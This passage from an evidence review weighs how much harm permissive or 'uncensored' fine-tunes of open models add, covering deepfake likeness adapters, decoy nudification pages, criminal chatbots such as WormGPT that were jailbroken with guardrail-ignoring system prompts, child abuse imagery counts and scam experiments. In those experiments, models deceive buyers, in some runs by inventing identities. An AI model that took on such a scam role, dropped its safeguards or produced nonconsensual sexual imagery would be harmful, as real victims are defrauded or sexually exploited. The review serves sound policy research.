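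The same wide definition affects their findings about software. They identified 52 websites that ran on uncensored models. Of these, 37 offered adult role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. One role-play service, Muah.AI, had more than 14,000 active users and had renamed two of Hartford's Dolphin models so that customers would not recognise them. Two security professionals reviewed candidate programs on GitHub by hand and found 229 that used uncensored models. They judged that most had benign purposes and that 14 provided malicious services, all of them adult role-play or storytelling.

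10a Labs found much more malicious use in a larger sample of 1,643 GitHub applications that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. An AI classifier labelled 411 of them, or 25%, explicitly malicious, meaning that their developers had designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or other content that exploits the missing safeguards. It labelled the remaining 1,232, or 75%, ambiguous.

The classifier labeled none of the applications benign, even though 16% of them process documents. "Ambiguous" therefore seems to include a good deal of ordinary software, so the result doesn't show that every application is at least suspect. The 25% is also uncertain, because nobody checked the classifier's work, and it is a share of applications rather than of actual use. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) in total, or roughly seven each, and one program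 advertised as an advanced malware generator had 25 stars.

Hartford's Dolphin models power 30% of the applications. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to convenience, because Dolphin is in Ollama's standard library and developers can install it with a single command. Ollama appears in the instructions for 43% of the applications, and direct downloads from Hugging Face in only 14%. Developers are choosing partly by what is easiest to install, so Dolphin's lead is poor evidence that people prefer its values, which is a problem for the discovery argument. The growth in new applications, from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025, began before Heretic existed.

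Criminals also discuss these models. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings involving uncensored models on three underground forums. Twenty promoted applications built on them, and the rest explained how to build one's own. This small count is a poor measure of how much crime involves the models, because nobody needs to buy or advertise a model that anyone can download for free.

### What people type

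People who run models at home give mostly ordinary reasons for doing so. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments from r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run open models on their own machines. Members wanted privacy, reliability and a chance to experiment, and some wanted to get round what they considered censorship. This confirms that legitimate demand exists, but not what share of total demand it makes up, since people who use models for fraud have no reason to say so on a public forum.

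Servers that leak their users' prompts show more directly what people use the models for. In March 2025 the cybersecurity company UpGuard (2025) looked for computers running llama.cpp, a free program for language models, that their owners had left open to the internet. It found about 400 at any one time, 117 of which exposed their latest prompt. Fifty showed the same test question about the uncertainty principle in physics, and 44 were blank. Most of the others also looked like tests. The exceptions were three chatbots with long, elaborate erotic role-plays, each running on a different model.

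UpGuard recorded two of the three servers every minute for 24 hours and collected 952 different messages from 108 scenarios, not the hundreds of scenarios that the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1020* refers to. Five of the scenarios involved sexual activity with fictional children, whose ages UpGuard put at between 7 and 12. No real child was involved. The finding proves that some people use open models in this way, but 5 in 108 is not an estimate of how common it is, because the sample covers two servers on one day and a careful user, criminal or otherwise, would not have left a server open.

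A much larger survey, *Silent Brothers* by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, looked at operators' instructions instead of users' messages. It covers 175,108 computers on which Ollama was open to the internet at some point during 293 days of scanning. Many operators give a model a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that it receives before any user's message. According to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2026), the researchers could read the system prompts for about a quarter of the models and judged that 7.5% of those prompts could enable harm. The uses they listed included hacking, harassment, fraud and, in some cases, child sexual abuse material. The survey did not establish whether anyone had acted on the instructions.

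At least 201 of the computers, about 0.1% of the total, used a standard "uncensored" template that told the model to drop its safeguards. The true number is probably higher because most system prompts were hidden. These operators had changed the model's instructions, but not necessarily its weights. The same template can be given to an ordinary Llama or Qwen model, which may or may not follow it, so a harmful system prompt does not show that its author needed a permissive fine-tune.

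## Image fine-tunes of real people: supply, demand and observed requests

By the end of 2024, Civitai offered more than 34,000 models, each made to depict a real person, usually a woman. People who want a fake nude may no longer need such a model, because some general image editors will undress the woman in an uploaded photograph. The Civitai models are clearly fine-tunes, but the editors may be ordinary open models, so it is uncertain how much of the editors' misuse to attribute to permissive fine-tunes.

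Most of the Civitai models are LoRA adapters, which, unlike abliteration, can give a model a new ability. An image model that wasn't trained on pictures of a classmate cannot draw her face, even if its refusals have been removed, until somebody trains an adapter on photographs of her. A user can then combine that adapter with a model that is good at generating pornography.

### Adapters that anyone could download

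*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 models on Civitai that their makers had tagged "Celebrity". In an initial check, models with this tag almost always made photorealistic pictures of a named person. About 80% of the tagged models were LoRA adapters. People had downloaded the tagged models 14.9 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 times each.

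The finding that 96% of the targets were women comes from a smaller sample. Hawkins and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models named after Stable Diffusion or Flux, two popular families of open image models. They left out plain copies and little-used models, and on Civitai they kept only LoRA adapters. They read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349 models and judged that 2,083 depicted real people, 2,008 of them women.

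| Models that depicted a real person | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 799 of 7,119 (11%) |
| Flux | 186 of 1,286 (14%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) |

Flux came out in August 2024, and by December 44.3% of new Flux adapters on Civitai depicted real people. These adapters received 21% of all downloads in the Civitai Flux sample, enough to distort any ranking of what people want from an image model.

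Making an adapter takes little data or computing power. Guidance on Civitai recommended 20 to 30 photographs of the person, though some of the most popular adapters used about 200. According to a video tutorial, training took as little as 15 minutes on a high-end home graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Hawkins and colleagues took these figures from tutorials and model descriptions and did not test them. Many people have 20 photographs of themselves on social media, and one adapter depicted an Instagram user with fewer than 10,000 followers.

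Money does not seem to have been the main motive. Civitai users can tip one another in a virtual currency, and the 34,439 models had earned about $1,500 in total tips, roughly four cents each. A few enthusiasts uploaded many models, including one account with 975, while half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one.

The number of models meant for sexual pictures is harder to establish. Makers had tagged 14.5% of them "sexy" but well under 1% "nude" or "nsfw" (not safe for work). Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so makers had good reason to leave such tags out. However, the rule applied only to the images on display, not to what a model could produce once downloaded. Some likeness models also have other uses. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* mentions two of Vladimir Putin, which people might want for satire. The 14.9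 million downloads therefore do not measure how many sexual deepfakes people made or tried to make. *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025), by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, discloses that Hawkins worked at Google DeepMind, which makes closed image generators, during the research, but that Google did not fund it.

File names sometimes reveal a purpose that tags leave out. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* described tools aimed at American politicians. A single user hosted more than a dozen of these adapters, and the targets included sitting members of Congress, a senior judge and a prominent woman in the White House. None had an age check, and all broke Hugging Face's rule against sexual content made without consent. The file names showed that the adapters were for use with BigLust,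 a model that people mainly use to generate pornography, so a host could have recognised them as purpose-built abuse models from the names alone.

Many of the likeness adapters on Hugging Face came from Civitai, which banned models of real people in May 2025. By July, 404 Media had counted 5,000 such models on Hugging Face. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* traced most of the celebrity adapters it found to an effort to archive Civitai's collection.

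A newer survey, *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), counted far fewer models of real people. It searched eight sites with 99 terms based on the sites' own rules, such as "nudify", and up to May 2026 found 23,947 image models that advertised something the rules prohibited or restricted. Three-quarters offered sexual or nude content, but only 935, or 4%, advertised the likeness of a real person. The lower count does not show that supply fell from 34,439 to 935, because a keyword search can easily miss an adapter whose page gives only a woman's name, and Civitai had by then banned such models. The survey suggests that most openly sexual image models are not built around a real person, so a host could remove likeness adapters and keep most sexual image models.

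### Requests that came with a payment

Payments are a stronger sign of demand than free downloads, and Civitai let users offer them through "bounties", public requests with a reward for whoever fulfils them best. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers 4,847 bounties posted between 15 October 2023 and 30 January 2025. The payments averaged between five and six dollars, although some requesters seem to have paid more through other channels.

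Requesters wanted a LoRA adapter in 2,984 of the bounties (62%) and finished images in 30%. An adapter is more useful to a requester than a picture because it can produce any number of pictures, and other people can use it too if its maker shares it.

Ghosh and colleagues classed 48% of the bounties as not safe for work. The weekly share rose steadily, passed half by September 2024 and kept growing. They counted every bounty with an example image that Civitai rated "R" or above, which also covers graphic violence, so the category is somewhat wider than sexual content. Only 17% of the bounties had an image in the site's most explicit class. The share of these requests can also rise without any increase in their number.

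Requests to depict a real person made up 323 of the bounties, or 7%. The target was a woman in 289 of them (89%) and a man in 31. Actors were the largest group. Only 24 of the 323 were openly explicit, and 23 of those targeted women.

The figure of 24 is probably too low. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did the initial sorting, but it refused to process very explicit pictures, so for bounties with explicit ratings it was given only the title and description. It could have missed a request that showed a woman's photograph without naming her. The distinction between safe and explicit requests also matters less when the product is an adapter, because someone can order an adapter of an actress with non-explicit example pictures and then run it with BigLust to make explicit images.

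Civitai displayed a notice on some of these pages that only work-safe, non-commercial images of the real person were allowed, with a way for that person to request the bounty's removal. The notice appeared on 85.6% of the work-safe requests for real people but on only 14 of the 24 explicit ones (58.3%, a rough figure given so few cases). It was missing from the other ten, although those requests plainly conflicted with it. The notice also did little for a woman who didn't know the page existed. Civitai banned all bounties for real people in August 2024, but some requests continued.

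Consent would remove the main objection to these requests, but nobody on the site could check it. In four bounties, the requester claimed to be the target or the target's spouse. One made this claim only after other users had questioned the ethics of the request.

### Requests typed into a decoy

Commissioning an adapter takes some planning, but using an image editor takes only a photograph and an instruction. Hugging Face lets users publish free demonstration pages, called Spaces, where visitors can run a model in their browser. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, set up its own image-editing Spaces to find out what visitors would ask for, and *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) reports the results. These decoys did not advertise sexual content. They logged each picture and instruction, then returned an error message instead of an image.

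In one week the decoys received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. About 790 of these (73%) were sexual, and the rest were everyday jobs such as restoring old photographs. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 95% of those people were women. About 53 of the sexual requests (6.7%) targeted a minor.

Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 classified the requests so that the researchers didn't have to look at them. Bouchaud and Semenzin checked some of its labels by hand but do not give an error rate. A small error would hardly affect the 73%, but it could greatly change the count of requests involving minors. If Gemma mistook 2% of the adults in sexual requests for children and made no other errors, about 15 of the 53 requests would be false alarms. It could also have mistaken children for adults. In a later technical note, *Automated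 Detection of NCII Capability*, Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026) put requests that targeted children at up to 4.5% of the total, or about 49. Neither figure counts actual images, on which police and hotlines have separate evidence.

The people who used the decoys were not a random sample. Bouchaud and Semenzin regard the 73% as a lower bound because their pages did not advertise nudity. That is reasonable for Spaces that do advertise it, but for image editing in general the figure is more likely to be too high. Someone who wants to remove a background can use any mainstream app, while someone whose request was refused there has a reason to try an obscure free page. The number of people involved is also unknown, because the researchers kept no record of accounts or devices, to protect privacy. Since every attempt failed, some visitors probably reworded a request and tried again.

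The requests are still good evidence of intent, since visitors presumably thought the editor worked, but they are weaker evidence of harm. Bouchaud and Semenzin could not tell how many of the photographs showed real people and how many were AI-generated. The logs also cannot show what visitors would have done with the results. Making a fake nude of a classmate already wrongs her, but much of the damage comes from sending it to other people.

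### Whether the editors were fine-tunes

Bouchaud and Semenzin also checked whether working Spaces would provide what people had requested from the decoys. They took the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories on 25 June 2026 and had GLM-5.2, a language model, read the source code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% contained any check on the output, and none checked the user's instructions or pictures. A filter inside the underlying model would not appear in that code, so they also tested the nine models behind the top image-editing Spaces. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman with a plain request to make her topless, and seven did so.

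This small test used a single request, but it made no attempt to trick the models, so the seven had no effective safeguard against even the most obvious misuse. Whether the result is evidence against permissive fine-tunes depends on where those seven models came from, and Bouchaud and Semenzin do not name them. According to WIRED, the pages for the nine mostly described them as general image editors, not nudification tools. Leonie Oehmig, who studies deepfake abuse at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, told WIRED that many image models were trained on sexual images from the internet and can produce explicit content unless somebody adds safeguards.

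An image editor that was never trained to refuse has no refusals to remove, so it is not a permissive fine-tune. If the seven editors were ordinary releases, the test shows a danger of open image models and of hosting them without filters, and deleting every permissive fine-tune from Hugging Face would not have changed the result.

Both sorts of editor were popular on Hugging Face in mid-2026. A Space for FLUX.2, a general model, had 953 likes, a collection of add-ons for the Qwen image editor had about 1,680, and a version of the Qwen editor labelled "NSFW" had 712. Some of the seven were therefore probably ordinary releases, perhaps with harmless add-ons, but likes do not show which models the researchers tested. The audit should not count as a measure of what fine-tunes add.

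A better test would send the same request to an original image-editing model and to its popular fine-tunes. Bouchaud and Faddoul have built much of what this would require. Their program sends a picture to a Hugging Face Space and checks whether the result is sexual and whether the face still matches. It can reach most popular image-editing Spaces, because 83% of the 55 top trending ones use Gradio, a toolkit that usually accepts automated requests. In August 2026 the program found several Spaces that could undress people, but Bouchaud and Faddoul do not report how many used fine-tunes.

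The program would not detect likeness adapters, because it compares the face in the result with the face in an uploaded photograph, and people using an adapter don't have to upload a photograph. A Space is easier to control than a downloaded adapter, though, because it runs through Hugging Face's site, where the company could filter inputs and outputs.

### Images that people post

In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) examined which pictures people actually make and share, which neither the adapters nor the decoys show. They studied a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where users ask one another for sexual images of particular people. Over 41 days ending on 8 March 2026, they identified 15,902 synthetic sexual images and 8,203 videos. The board exists largely for this purpose, so these counts don't show how common such requests are elsewhere.

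On this board, 55.8% of the items showed people who were not celebrities. Earlier studies had found only 4.7%, but part of the difference arises because some of that research covered MrDeepFakes, which allowed only celebrity targets. The new figure also depends on an AI classifier that was about 88% accurate on a test set of 100 images. If it failed to recognise a little-known influencer, it counted her as a private person. The detectors could tell whether a picture was synthetic but not whether the woman in it existed, so the total may include some invented people.

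Much of this material came from open models. A commercial detector attributed 42.4% of the images to the Stable Diffusion family and 66.5% of the videos to Wan, an open model that can turn one photograph into a short clip. Each label covers both the original release and its fine-tunes, so these figures do not show how many items needed a fine-tune.

Users of the board also shared fine-tuned models, most of which depicted famous women. But most people in the pictures were not famous, and recognisable people accounted for only 3.6% of requests in AI Forensics' decoys, so ready-made celebrity adapters cannot explain most of what people on these sites make or ask for. Some producers may train a private adapter on photographs the requester supplies, or use a fine-tune that adds sexual poses to any picture. Others may need only a general model and one photograph. Removing public likeness adapters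 would mainly protect famous women. An editor that works from a single photograph, fine-tuned or not, is probably the greater danger to somebody like the classmate.

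## Reported cases of fraud, harassment and child abuse imagery

The link between permissive fine-tunes and harm to other people is best documented for child sexual abuse imagery. Analysts have found the adapters that offenders share, including some trained on pictures of identified victims. The evidence on fraud is much weaker. It comes largely from advertisements for criminal chatbots, and some of those chatbots turned out to run on mainstream commercial models. The best-known case of harassment by text is a stunt from 2022, and people still disagree about whether it hurt anyone.

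### WormGPT

In mid-2023 a chatbot named WormGPT went on sale on HackForums, an English-language hacking forum, for between €500 and €5,000. Its seller promised that it would help with "all sorts of illegal stuff". Krebs on Security (2023) traced the seller to Rafael Morais, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer. Morais said the service had run since its launch on GPT-J 6B, an open-weight model that EleutherAI published in 2021. He would not say where the service's models came from, so the claim that it ran on GPT-J rests on his word.

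If Morais was telling the truth about building WormGPT on GPT-J, it had no refusals to remove, because EleutherAI had never trained GPT-J to refuse anything. Morais said the size of its dataset set his service apart. WormGPT was therefore an abuse model because of how it was marketed, but a fraudster could have downloaded GPT-J, which was also compliant, for free.

The security company SlashNext asked WormGPT for an email pressuring an employee to pay a fake invoice, and found the result persuasive. Morais, WormGPT's developer, said about 200 customers had paid for the service. Neither the test nor the sales figure shows that anyone lost money.

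Morais also described WormGPT differently to different audiences. He told Krebs on Security that it had "no difference from any other uncensored AI", or even from ChatGPT with a jailbreak, which is a prompt worded to get round a model's refusals. If so, it added little to what criminals could already do. But on Exploit, a more serious criminal forum, he promised malware that almost no antivirus program would detect. He had reason to play the product down to a journalist and talk it up to buyers. One commentator quoted by ReversingLabs at the time called GPT-J "practically ancient history", and another thought a teenager could write the kind of code these tools produced.

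### Services that reused the name

WormGPT became a brand name that anyone could use. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes two services. One appeared on the criminal site BreachForums in February 2025 and ran on xAI's commercial model, Grok, with a system prompt telling it to ignore its guardrails. The other ran on a model from Mistral AI. SOCRadar found two public websites using the WormGPT name with no verifiable connection to the original developer, and thought such sites were either jailbroken versions of existing models or scams that took payment and delivered nothing. According to Digital Watch's *Underground AI tools marketed for hacking raise alarms among cybersecurity experts*, lifetime access to a later product, WormGPT 4, reportedly started at about $220.

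Kriminal.ai, which sells subscriptions to criminals and promises "no filters, no guardrails", appears to have a similar origin. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company ThreatDown found signs of Grok in both the service's code and the chatbot's answers. According to Red Sky Alliance, the security company Trellix could not tell whether another service, DarkGPT, was a modified local model or a front for someone else's model.

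So the firmest identifications are of a closed model, not a permissive fine-tune. This may be partly because a rented model is easier to identify. A service that sends its customers' questions to xAI must contain code that does so, whereas a service running its own copy of an open model can completely hide where the copy came from.

### Luciferus

Luciferus is the recent service most likely to involve a permissive fine-tune. Markovic (2026) reports in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* that the security company Sophos found it advertised on the hacking forum Exploit on 24 August 2026. The advertisement offered answers "without moral or ethical restrictions" from a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters, for $35 to $75 a month. The service's own website listed lower prices and different subscription names.

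Sophos could not verify the claims about the model. It judged with low confidence that Luciferus was built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. It also warned that many supposedly proprietary services are either fine-tuned open models or ordinary models with custom system prompts, so Luciferus may not be a fine-tune.

To test the service, Sophos bought the cheapest tier and asked for a simple remote access trojan, a program that gives an attacker control of someone else's computer. Luciferus returned source code and an explanation in Russian. The researchers did not run the code to see whether it worked. As with WormGPT, no victim has been named.

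### What advertisements leave out

Advertisements are a poor guide to how much crime involves these models, because sellers may not find buyers. Rapid7, another security company, found that many criminal AI services were short-lived, deceptive or rebranded, though it thought the demand was real. Counting advertisements would therefore exaggerate the number of distinct tools, and it would also miss people who don't buy any. ReliaQuest reviewed discussions on dark-web forums and concluded that criminals were losing interest in products like FraudGPT and becoming more interested in jailbreaking commercial models or switching to uncensored open-weight ones. Others may build their own chatbots using the instructions that Lin and colleagues found on underground forums.

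Observations of real attackers are more useful, and one from Cisco Talos, a security research group, bears directly on marginal harm. Talos analysts watched an attacker give up on a model with safeguards and switch to an uncensored version, which completed the task. But Talos also found that safeguards seldom stopped attackers. Most of the time, the attackers told a model that they were allowed to do what they were asking for, and it complied.

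### Harassment by text and image

GPT-4chan was also built on GPT-J. Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released it in June 2022 after training it on more than three years of posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, which is notorious for racism and antisemitism. He then used the model to run bots on the same board without telling its users, and the bots posted tens of thousands of messages within days. Kilcher announced the model himself and published its weights on Hugging Face, so there is no doubt about which model he used.

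Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University wrote an open letter condemning the release of the bots, and hundreds of researchers signed it. They accepted that there could be good reasons to train a model on toxic speech, such as learning to detect it, but saw no reasonable case for deploying the model on people who had not agreed to take part. Kilcher called the project a prank and argued that the bots' posts were no worse than those already on the board.

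That argument is about marginal harm, and it has some force for that board. It is a weaker defense of publishing the weights, since anyone who downloaded them could use the model on a site where such abuse was not normal. Hugging Face later disabled downloads. Of the cases here, GPT-4chan comes closest to a harmful experiment with values, because the training gave GPT-J a new outlook rather than removing refusals. But the critics objected to Kilcher posting the model's output to strangers, which he could have avoided while still training and studying it.

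Written harassment is hard to trace to a model. A threatening message looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote it, and people need little help to write one. Police can usually prove the offence without establishing how the offender wrote the message.

Images leave more evidence. In September 2026 an American court sentenced James Strahler to 15 years in prison, the first sentence under the Take It Down Act, a 2025 federal law against posting intimate images without consent. *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that his crimes included real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence against numerous victims. According to TechSpot, he altered pictures of people in his community, including children he knew, and more than 700 of the resulting images and animations were posted to a website for child sexual abuse material. He clearly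 harmed identifiable people, but TechSpot's account of the investigation describes the tool only as "AI software", which could mean anything from a local fine-tune to a commercial app.

### Adapters trained on abused children

The evidence on child abuse imagery is more direct. The Internet Watch Foundation is a British charity whose analysts have legal permission to view such material so that they can get it removed. Its report *Harm without limits* (2026) describes a dark-web forum, which its analysts examined in December 2025, that offered 202 models built to generate abuse imagery. Some of the models reproduced the likenesses of identified abuse victims, child actors or child sports celebrities. Others depicted particular sexual acts or age groups.

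One victim, whom the foundation calls Olivia, was sexually abused between the ages of three and eight. Analysts know her well because pictures of the abuse have circulated widely. She is now in her twenties. Offenders have used those pictures to train LoRA adapters, which they have offered as free downloads. Each adapter lets its users create images of her in abuse that did not happen.

According to the foundation, open models remain the "tool of choice" for offenders who generate this material. The models run on the offender's own computer, accept any prompt, and have no effective moderation or detection. Members of some dark-web forums advise against cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine because a company could trace their activity, and some forums ban people who use these services.

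This is expert testimony, and the foundation does not break down its image counts by model. Dark-web forums also attract the offenders who care most about anonymity, so offenders elsewhere may rely less on local models. On the open web, analysts have found companion sites that generate criminal images alongside explicit chats with simulated child characters. Users of those sites do not need to download a model or know which one they are using.

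Even fine-tunes made for adult pornography can produce images of children. In Stanford Law School's *The Legal & Technical Challenges of Computer-Generated CSAM*, a discussion among researchers, one participant says that makers of sexual models based on Stable Diffusion told users to exclude the word "child" to avoid creating child abuse imagery by accident. If so, removing only the models advertised for abuse would leave some of the danger.

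### What the British counts show

In 2025 the foundation confirmed that 8,029 AI-generated images and videos showed realistic child sexual abuse. The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443. Of these videos, 65% fell into Category A, the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of criminal videos that were not AI-generated.

The total grew much less. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports 15,036 images and videos for 2024 and 2025 together, which implies about 7,000 in 2024. On that basis, the total rose by roughly 15% and the number of still images fell by about a third. The foundation's analysts have seen offenders move from stills to video. The release of several open video models in 2025 may have contributed, since offenders started using them immediately.

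These counts also depend on where analysts look and what the public reports to them. In 2025 the foundation recorded 491 reports containing such material, up from 193. A single report can contain many files, so finding two forums with large collections could change the annual total even if offenders produced the same amount.

The counts are still more likely to understate the problem than to exaggerate it, because offenders can train an adapter offline and share it through encrypted networks that no analyst can search. Some threads where they exchange models have received tens of thousands of views, though not every viewer necessarily downloaded a model.

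### Why American reports look so much larger

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, to which American technology companies must report suspected child abuse material. It received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. These figures count reports, not synthetic images, so their more than 300-fold rise in two years does not measure growth in the number of such images.

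Most of the increase came from mistaken reports by Amazon, which had scanned public web images before using them to train its models and reported 1,098,047 possible matches. On review, it found that 99.6% were false positives and retracted them. The 4,376 files confirmed as abuse material had been found on the web, not generated by an Amazon model. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, attributes months of public misunderstanding partly to the reporting form, on which companies ticked the same box for known abuse images in training data and for newly generated ones.

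NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* has since broken the 2025 total down.

| Subject of the report | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scan of training data | 1.1 million |
| Use of AI on an abuse file, with no text prompt included | more than 145,000 |
| Some connection with AI, but too little information to tell what | more than 133,000 |
| Attempt to generate abuse material from an uploaded file and a prompt | more than 30,000 |
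| Abuse material in other companies' training data | more than 12,000 |
| Generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | more than 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as sexual chat | more than 3,000 |

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* records a combined 182,000 reports of people possessing, generating or attempting to generate child abuse imagery. Only about 4% are for generating or possessing it. The rest are for attempts to generate it with an AI tool, which may have refused.

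Counts of confirmed files are a better measure. From January 2023 to December 2025, NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies had marked only about 11,000 files that way in the same period. Synthetic material is a small share of what NCMEC receives, since companies sent it 61.8 million files of all kinds in 2025 alone. NCMEC has also identified more than 275 direct victims, and in many of those cases the offender was someone in the child's life.

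These figures don't show how many of the images came from permissive fine-tunes. A company can report only what it sees on its own service. If someone runs an altered image model on a laptop, nobody files a report unless that person later sends or uploads an image through a service that checks for abuse material. The American figures are therefore mainly evidence about online services, and are weakest as evidence about private use of downloaded models.

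### Prosecutions that identify the tool

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Man Arrested for Producing, Distributing, and Possessing AI-Generated Images of Minors*, Steven Anderegg, a software engineer from Wisconsin, used Stable Diffusion to make thousands of sexual images of young children and sent some of them to a 15-year-old boy on Instagram, which reported the account. He had also allegedly explained to the boy how he made the images, which is partly why the model is known. His private use of the model might not have been reported if he had kept the images to himself.

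According to the appeal court's opinion, reproduced in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the government alleges that Anderegg installed Stable Diffusion on his laptop and added components that enabled it to depict genitals. These may have been adapters or another kind of fine-tune, but the opinion's account of the facts does not identify them. No trial has yet tested the allegation, and the government concedes that the images in the charges do not depict a real child.

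That concession mattered in August 2026, when the court upheld the dismissal of the possession charge. It held that earlier Supreme Court rulings protect the possession of obscene material at home if no real child appears in it. The charges of producing, distributing and sending the images remain. The ruling removes one way to prosecute people who never share the images they make, who were already the least likely to appear in court records.

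Danish law leaves less room for this defence. In October 2026 Denmark's Supreme Court upheld an 18-month sentence for a 31-year-old man who had made 36,209 abuse images with AI and sold such material to customers around the world. According to B.T.'s *Højesteret straffer kunstigt overgrebsmateriale med børn som rigtige billeder* (2026), the court held that the sentence should not depend on whether the children were fictional. The newspaper does not name the model he used.

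In one of the best-known British cases, Hugh Nelson was sentenced in 2024 to 18 years in prison for offences that included turning photographs of real children into sexual abuse imagery. Boing Boing's *Man who used AI to create CSAM jailed for 18 years* (2024) names the program he used as Daz 3D, commercial software for creating three-dimensional figures, which had an AI function. Some of his customers supplied photographs of children they knew, and he earned about £5,000. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Man who used AI technology to create child sexual abuse images jailed* adds that he had encouraged people online to rape children. A count of AI-related prosecutions would include his case, but it is not evidence of harm from permissive fine-tunes, because Daz 3D is not an open-weight model.

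Most official descriptions are vaguer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Topeka Man Sentenced to 25 Years for Artificial Intelligence Related Child Exploitation* says that a Kansas man uploaded photographs of women and children he knew to a "publicly available" AI platform. In a Missouri case, Department of Justice lawyers described an AI image website that the defendant used to depict female celebrities as abused children. Either service could have used a permissive fine-tune, an ordinary open model or a closed one.

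Prosecutors have to prove what the images show and who made or shared them, and the version of the model is seldom relevant to either. Investigators can sometimes identify the version, because image files may record the model, software and adapters used to make them. But anyone can remove that information, and once a few other accounts have shared an image, it may be impossible to tell which model made it.

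## How much of the harm would happen without permissive fine-tunes

Court records and incident reports seldom identify the model used in a crime, so estimates of how much harm permissive fine-tunes add must rely on experiments and on what offenders can get elsewhere. The amount varies greatly by type of harm. Ordinary models, including some closed ones, will write most of what a scammer needs, and in early 2026 a closed service filled a social network with sexualised pictures of real women. Permissive fine-tunes probably add most to child abuse imagery, while their effect on hacking is the hardest to estimate.

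### Two simulated scams

Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026), in *Cheap Date?*, asked whether AI agents could run a romance scam more cheaply than scam-centre workers. They built an artificial online world with a dating site, a social network and webmail, and gave each of 19 models ten attempts to take a victim from first contact to an email that requested a bank transfer and gave the payment details. According to EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026), 21 of the 190 runs got that far, all with open models. With ten runs per model, at least three models must have succeeded. Some smaller models could not complete the whole sequence, and the leading closed models generally stopped earlier.

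This is probably evidence about ordinary open models, not permissive fine-tunes. The abstract of *Cheap Date?* describes the dangerous models only as "moderately sized open-source models" and does not mention uncensored versions. The researchers also used the same setup for every model, without jailbreaks or model-specific adjustments. If the 21 successes came from standard releases, deleting every permissive fine-tune would not have prevented any of them.

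A successful run cost about $0.20, and Francis, Bright and Gallacher estimate that capable open models could cut a scammer's costs by more than 90%. But they programmed the victims to comply so they could watch an agent go through every stage, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would pay. If one in a thousand did, the model would cost roughly $200 per paying victim, and the scammer would also have to keep replacing accounts that the dating sites closed.

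Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, tested a simpler fraud. A seller offers free patio furniture, asks for a $70 delivery fee in advance, and never delivers. If the buyer hesitates, the seller will take $35 now and $35 on arrival. Ten models each played the seller in 120 conversations, 30 with each of four buyers who ranged from credulous to guarded. The same model played the buyer. The seller's instructions, which never used the word "scam", told the model to get the buyer to send money and to discourage collection in person. In 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%), the buyer paid in advance.

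All ten were standard releases. The table leaves out the few conversations in which the buyer walked away or nothing was settled.

| Model | Weights | Refused or warned the buyer | Buyer paid in advance | Seller agreed to payment on delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Open | 1 | 104 | 2 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 0 | 102 | 10 |
| Kimi | Open | 13 | 99 | 4 |
| Nemotron | Open | 0 | 92 | 1 |
| Qwen | Open | 0 | 89 | 12 |
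| Muse | Open | 55 | 58 | 1 |
| GPT | Closed | 0 | 90 | 29 |
| Sonnet | Closed | 0 | 78 | 41 |
| Opus | Closed | 7 | 25 | 88 |
| Grok | Closed | 120 | 0 | 0 |

Buyers paid in 76% of the conversations with open models and 40% of those with closed ones. The closed models varied too much for their average to be very informative. Grok refused every time, while OpenAI's GPT took the money about as often as Qwen did. Anthropic's Opus usually abandoned the scam by agreeing to take payment when the furniture arrived.

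Open and closed models differed most clearly with guarded buyers, who wanted a name or phone number before paying. These buyers made all 50 of their payments to open models, mostly to Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM-5.3, which invented an identity. Sonnet and GPT nearly always agreed to payment on delivery instead.

For this scam, removing refusals from an open model could add very little harm. The six open models refused or warned the buyer in only 69 of 720 conversations, and Muse accounted for 55 of those. GLM-5.3, Qwen and Nemotron never refused, so abliterating them would have removed no refusals.

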